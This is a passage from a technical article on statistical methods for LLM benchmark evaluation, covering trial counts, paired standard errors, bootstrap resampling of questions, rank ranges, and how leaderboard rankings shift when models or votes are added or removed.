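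The number of trials should depend on the size of the benchmark. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) notes that DeepSeek used 64 trials on every benchmark when it tested its R1 model, whether the benchmark had 30 questions or 198. It recommends a pilot instead. The tester runs a few trials, measures the standard deviation $s$ between them, calculates how many are needed, and repeats the calculation as more results arrive. For a 95% margin of error of $E$, the usual formula is

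$$N = \left(\frac{1.96\,s}{E}\right)^2.$$

With 30 questions and a standard deviation of five points, a margin of one point requires about 96 trials. With 198 questions of similar difficulty, the standard deviation would fall to about 1.9 points, and 15 trials would be enough. Both tests need about 2,900 answers, but the larger one covers more than six times as many questions.

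## Whether a ranking survives other questions and other models

Running a 30-question contest 80 times gives a precise measure of how well each model does on those 30 questions. Most readers of the ranking care about other questions of the same kind, and a different set of 30 could favour a different model.

### Why more trials leave an error behind

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary collection. The accuracy gap between two models then has the two sources of error from the previous section: $V_q$, the variation in the true gap from question to question, and $V_t$, the random variation between trials. Miller combines them into a formula for the smallest true gap that a comparison will detect 80% of the time, if it also has a 5% risk of a false alarm when the models are equal:

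$$\delta = 2.80\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\left(V_q+\frac{V_t}{N}\right)}$$

As an illustration, suppose that each model's chances of passing the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the two models' chances have a correlation of $\rho$. Then $V_t = 1/3$ and $V_q = (1-\rho)/6$. For a contest with 30 questions, the smallest detectable gaps are:

| Trials per question | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
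|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 points | 30 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 11 points |
| 80 | 15 points | 7 points |
| Unlimited | 15 points | 7 points |

Even if the models largely agree on which questions are hard, a contest of this size can't reliably detect gaps smaller than about seven points. The average accuracies of five models on AIME 2025 were within 1.4 points of each other, so we can't tell from these scores how the models would rank on other questions.

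Miller calculates that, with a correlation of 0.5, detecting a three-point gap takes about 1,000 questions. The calculation uses $V_q = 1/9$, but its assumptions give 1/12, so the result should be about 730. It also assumes no random variation between trials. With one sampled answer per question, the number rises to about 3,600.

Miller also warns against treating repeated answers to one question as independent. If a model passes half of its 2,400 question-trials, treating them all as independent gives its accuracy a standard error of 1.0 percentage point. But if its chances of passing each question are spread evenly as above, the choice of 30 questions alone contributes 5.3 points.

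Wang makes a similar criticism of Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, because its published confidence intervals cover only the variation between runs. Scores also depend on which questions are chosen, even if a model always gives the same answers. In Wang's example, one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. On another 100 questions, each score would typically change by about five, so a lead of two is weak evidence that the second model is better.

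### Testing the gap between two models

Two models that answer the same questions can be compared question by question. Let $d_m = (c_{im}-c_{jm})/N$ be the difference between their pass rates on question $m$, and let $\bar d$ be the average difference, which equals the gap in accuracy. The paired standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M}(d_m-\bar d)^2}{M(M-1)}}.$$

This formula covers both sources of error, because both make $d_m$ vary from question to question.

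Suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions once, with these results:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 58 | 12 |
| **A fails** | 6 | 24 |

A's accuracy is 70% and B's is 64%. The difference $d_m$ is 1 on 12 questions, −1 on six and 0 on the other 82, so

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{18-100\times 0.06^2}{100\times 99}} \approx 0.042.$$

The gap is 6 points with a standard error of 4.2, and the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 14 points. If the models had answered two separate sets of 100 questions, the standard error would be 6.6 points, because differences in question difficulty would no longer partly cancel out.

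The sign test answers a slightly different question. It looks only at the 18 questions that exactly one model passed and asks how often a split at least as uneven as 12–6 would occur if each model were equally likely to win each one:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=12}^{18}\binom{18}{k}\frac{1}{2^{18}} \approx 0.24$$

Two equally good models would produce a split this uneven about a quarter of the time, so the results are weak evidence that A is better. Wang shows that the paired standard error, the bootstrap and the sign test agree when there are many decisive questions. With only 18, they agree only roughly. Dividing the gap by its standard error and using the normal distribution gives a p-value of about 0.16 instead of about 0.25.

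A Bayesian calculation with a flat prior over the four cells of the table gives A about a 92% chance of being the better model. The p-value of 0.24 doesn't mean that this chance is 76%. A 92% chance may be enough for someone who has to choose between the two models today, but it is too low to support a claim that A is better. If the pattern of results stayed the same, a test would need about 385 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

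Many leaderboards publish only each model's accuracy. For these, Wang offers a rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, that the standard error of the gap between two models is usually close to the standard error of one model's accuracy, $\sqrt{a(1-a)/M}$. For model A the rule gives 4.6 points, while the individual answers give 4.2. The rule assumes one answer per question, and it understates the error on multiple-choice tests where the models do little better than guessing.

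### Resampling whole questions

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain accuracy because the formulas above are enough. It is more useful for a Bradley-Terry strength or a rank, both of which depend on many models at once. The analyst should draw at least 1,000 samples of whole questions with all their trials, and refit the strengths for each sample.

Drawing individual matches instead would make the intervals far too narrow. In the illustration with a correlation of 0.5, two models with 80 trials on each of 30 questions have 2,400 matches. If the matches were independent, the gap in accuracy would have a standard error of 1.3 points, but its actual standard error is 5.4 points, about four times as large. Drawing only trials also makes the intervals too narrow, because every sample contains the same 30 questions. Drawing questions and then trials within them makes the intervals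 too wide, because it counts the variation between trials twice.

The bootstrap can also produce infinite strengths. If a sample from the eight-question table leaves out questions 1 and 2, Z has no wins, and if it leaves out questions 3, 4 and 5, no model beats Y. About one sample in eight has one of these problems, so the analyst needs a prior and should use the same one for every sample.

Even a correct bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal distribution contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. If a model passes every question, both methods give an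 interval of zero width, even though the model could still fail another question.

For small benchmarks, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, including a version for paired results that accounts for the correlation between two models. In their simulations, none of the non-Bayesian methods for paired results had the right coverage with few questions. They give no equivalent interval for the ranks of 20 models, so a bootstrap on a 30-question contest should count as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

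Some benchmarks take several questions from the same template or passage of text, so those questions should be analyzed as a group. In Miller's calculations with Anthropic's models, allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics problem in several languages. A bootstrap can allow for it by resampling whole groups of related questions.

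Qiu tested this on samples of 100 school mathematics problems from different numbers of templates. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true accuracy.

| Templates in the sample | Treating problems as independent | Resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 51% | 85% |

Resampling templates helps a great deal, but only when there are enough of them. Qiu drew samples of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Resampling repositories gave 91% coverage with eight repositories and 53% with two. With one repository, coverage was zero because every resample was the same.

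Qiu used information from outside the sample, either other questions or earlier test results, to estimate $\rho$, here the correlation between results on questions from the same source. Multiplying the width of an ordinary interval by $\sqrt{1+(V-1)\rho}$, where $V$ is the number of questions per source, then brought coverage to between 93% and 98% in the samples with few sources. With ten problems from each template and $\rho = 0.74$, the interval has to be 2.8 times as wide. These results concern one model's accuracy, and an analyst comparing two models would need the correlation between the differences $d_m$ instead.

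The questions in *DiagnosticIQ* come from 118 rules, which are enough to resample. The 120 pooled contest questions come from only four contests, so it is better to resample questions within each contest. The resulting intervals apply to other questions like those in the four contests, but not to a fifth contest with a different style.

### From intervals to ranges of ranks

Leaderboards often print one interval beside each model's score, but Wang points out that such intervals can't describe every comparison. Two versions of one model may pass and fail nearly the same questions, so a small gap between them can be significant even though the same gap between either version and an unrelated model may be noise.

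A range of possible ranks is easier to interpret, and the bootstrap supplies one directly. If a model places between 3rd and 8th in the middle 95% of the samples, that is its range. The method is weaker when models are close, because every sample is drawn from the same results, so a model that came first by luck will still tend to rank high in the samples.

Paired tests give another range of possible ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models significantly better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse than it. Suppose four models answer 100 questions and the gap between any two has a standard error of 4.5 points, so a gap is significant if it exceeds 8.8 points.

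| Model | Accuracy | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | None | R, S | 1–2 |
| Q | 64% | None | S | 1–3 |
| R | 58% | P | S | 2–3 |
| S | 40% | P, Q, R | None | 4 |

P and Q could be in either order, and so could Q and R, but P is clearly better than R. The shared ranks described earlier for Bayes@N would lose that information.

With many models, some gaps will look significant by chance. Twenty equally good models form 190 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would produce nine or ten false differences on average. The Bonferroni correction, a simple remedy, divides the 5% equally among the pairs, so with 190 pairs a gap must exceed 3.65 standard errors instead of 1.96. For the six pairs in the table, the threshold is 2.64 standard errors, or 11.9 points, and the ranges stay the same.

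*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi et al., 2024) uses preference comparisons to construct a set of possible ranks for each model. It combines a small number of human judgments with many from an AI judge, and uses the human ones to correct for the AI judge's errors. Given enough data, the sets contain all the true ranks with a chosen probability. A benchmark with an answer key doesn't need the AI judge, but its ranks can also be reported as sets.

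The adaptive test by Balkır and colleagues can also report neighbouring models as tied if their order is still uncertain when the budget runs out. In the experiments with graded scores, orders given with at least 95% confidence matched those on the full benchmark 99% of the time.

### Adding or removing a model

Adding or removing a model can change how the others rank, even if the questions and answers stay the same. In the eight-question table, Bradley-Terry without ties puts X about 70 Elo points ahead of Y when only these two are in the pool, but adding Z puts Y first by five points.

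Adding an exact copy of Z makes the effect much stronger. The two copies always tie, so their matches with each other don't count, but X's 6–2 record and Y's 3–0 record against Z now count twice. Y's lead over X grows from five points to 55, even though the copy adds no information about any model. A leaderboard that lists several versions of the same model can have a milder form of this problem.

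Adding Z doesn't change how the other models rank by accuracy. It changes their scores under the Rasch model and under Bradley-Terry with ties counted as half-wins, but both methods still rank the models in order of accuracy.

Adding a model can also change the ranking under methods that reward rare successes. Under Davidson-Luce, where the models that pass a question share one point, X has 4.5 points and Y has 3.5 without Z. If a new model passed only questions 3, 4 and 5, X would share those points and fall to 3, behind Y.

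Hariri and colleagues tested whether their conclusions about single trials depend on the model pool. For each contest, they drew 1,000 random pools of 5, 10 and 15 models from the original 20 and repeated the single-trial test within each pool. The table gives the method that agreed best with the accuracy ranking over all 80 trials.

| Questions | Best method | Average tau-b across the three pool sizes | Spread between pools, 5 models | Spread between pools, 15 models |
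|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Greedy prior | 0.769–0.780 | 0.209 | 0.057 |
| AIME 2025 | Greedy prior | 0.797–0.802 | 0.144 | 0.038 |
| HMMT 2025 | Accuracy and others | 0.788–0.790 | 0.114 | 0.033 |
| BrUMO 2025 | Greedy prior | 0.854–0.858 | 0.136 | 0.032 |
| All four pooled | Accuracy and others | 0.863–0.866 | 0.084 | 0.023 |

The same method was best at every pool size, so the advice on which method to use with one trial doesn't depend on having 20 models. Its advantage was less consistent in small pools. On BrUMO, the greedy prior was best in about 69% of the five-model pools and at least 98% of the 15-model pools.

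The steady averages are less informative than they look. Apart from ties, tau-b is an average over pairs of models, and every pair is equally likely to appear in a random pool. If a method scores each model separately, as accuracy and the greedy prior do, its average over random pools must therefore be close to its result for all 20 models. The smaller spread in larger pools is also partly automatic, because any two pools of 15 different models drawn from the same 20 have at least ten in common.

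The experiment doesn't test whether adding a third model changes the order of two others. A direct test would remove each of the 20 models in turn, refit the strengths of the other 19 and count the pairs that change order.

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) ran a test of this kind on preference votes. From 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models, they removed the model they predicted would most influence the Bradley-Terry ranking, along with its 6.2% of the votes. Of the remaining 63 models, 28 changed rank, one of them by ten places, but Kendall's tau fell by only 0.03, which means that about 29 of 1,953 pairs changed order. On MT-Bench, a much smaller set of comparisons, removing the most influential model took away 30% of the votes but did not change the ranking of the others.

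The best predictor of a model's influence was how many other models it had faced. On a complete benchmark, every model faces all the others equally often, so no model can be influential for that reason. A model can still be influential through its ties, as Z is.

### Removing or changing a few results

The same framework searches for the smallest set of votes that would change a ranking. Oyarhoseini and colleagues give each vote a weight $w_n$, which is normally 1. Setting it to 0 drops the vote. Refitting the strengths for every possible change would be slow, so they estimate the effect from the slope

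$$\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial w_n} = -H^{-1}g_n.$$

Here $g_n$ measures how strongly vote $n$ pulls on the fitted strengths, and $H$ measures how tightly all the votes together constrain them. An upset has a large effect, especially if few other votes constrain the two models' strengths. The search picks the votes whose removal would most reduce the leader's advantage, then refits the strengths to check the result. It can also reverse votes or add new ones.

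The table shows how many changes were enough to put a different model first.

| Votes | Total | Dropped | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 50 | 25 |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 179 | 12 |

Reversing a vote takes a win from one model and gives it to the other, so changing a ranking usually requires about half as many reversals as removals. WebDev Arena is an exception.

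These numbers describe the worst case. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on the overall ranking. Even if removing a small percentage of matches would reverse a lead, that doesn't prove the lead is due to luck. If two models have 10,000 decisive matches, a lead of 200 wins is about two standard errors, yet removing 201 of the leader's wins, or about 2% of the matches, would reverse it. With more data, a significant lead can depend on an even smaller percentage.

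Oyarhoseini and colleagues therefore also used a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model's whole confidence interval had to move above the other's. Meeting this test took 13 times as many changes on average. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, for example, it required dropping 19 votes instead of two.

The framework was built for preference votes, where each vote can change without affecting the others. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, a single match can't be reversed alone, because turning X's win over Y into a loss means changing both models' answers. With 20 models, those two answers are used in 37 matches. It makes more sense to change one answer, which could be a lucky guess or a marking error, or to remove a question, which could have a faulty answer key.

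When models are ranked by accuracy, the smallest number of changes that would reverse their order can be counted directly. In the 100-question example, A leads B by six correct answers. Removing seven of the 12 questions that only A passed puts B ahead by 64 to 63. Changing seven marks also puts B ahead. If a corrected answer key turns A's pass into a fail and B's fail into a pass, the lead shrinks by two, so four such corrections are enough to reverse the order. This is a realistic concern, since Land and Bikel found wrong or disputable keys for at least 3% of the questions they examined.

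Repeated trials make each question more influential. On AIME 2025, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the five closely matched models were about 34 correct answers apart out of 2,400. If the highest-scoring model passed one question 60 times and the lowest passed it 20 times, removing that question would reverse their order. More trials don't prevent this, because they repeat the same questions.

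A response table also makes the slope formula unnecessary in most cases, because an analyst can remove each question in turn and refit the strengths exactly. With 30 questions, this takes 30 quick calculations. In the eight-question table, removing question 1, 2, 6, 7 or 8 puts X first under Bradley-Terry, while removing question 3, 4 or 5 leaves Y first. The answer keys for the first group most need checking, because Y's lead depends on each of those five questions.
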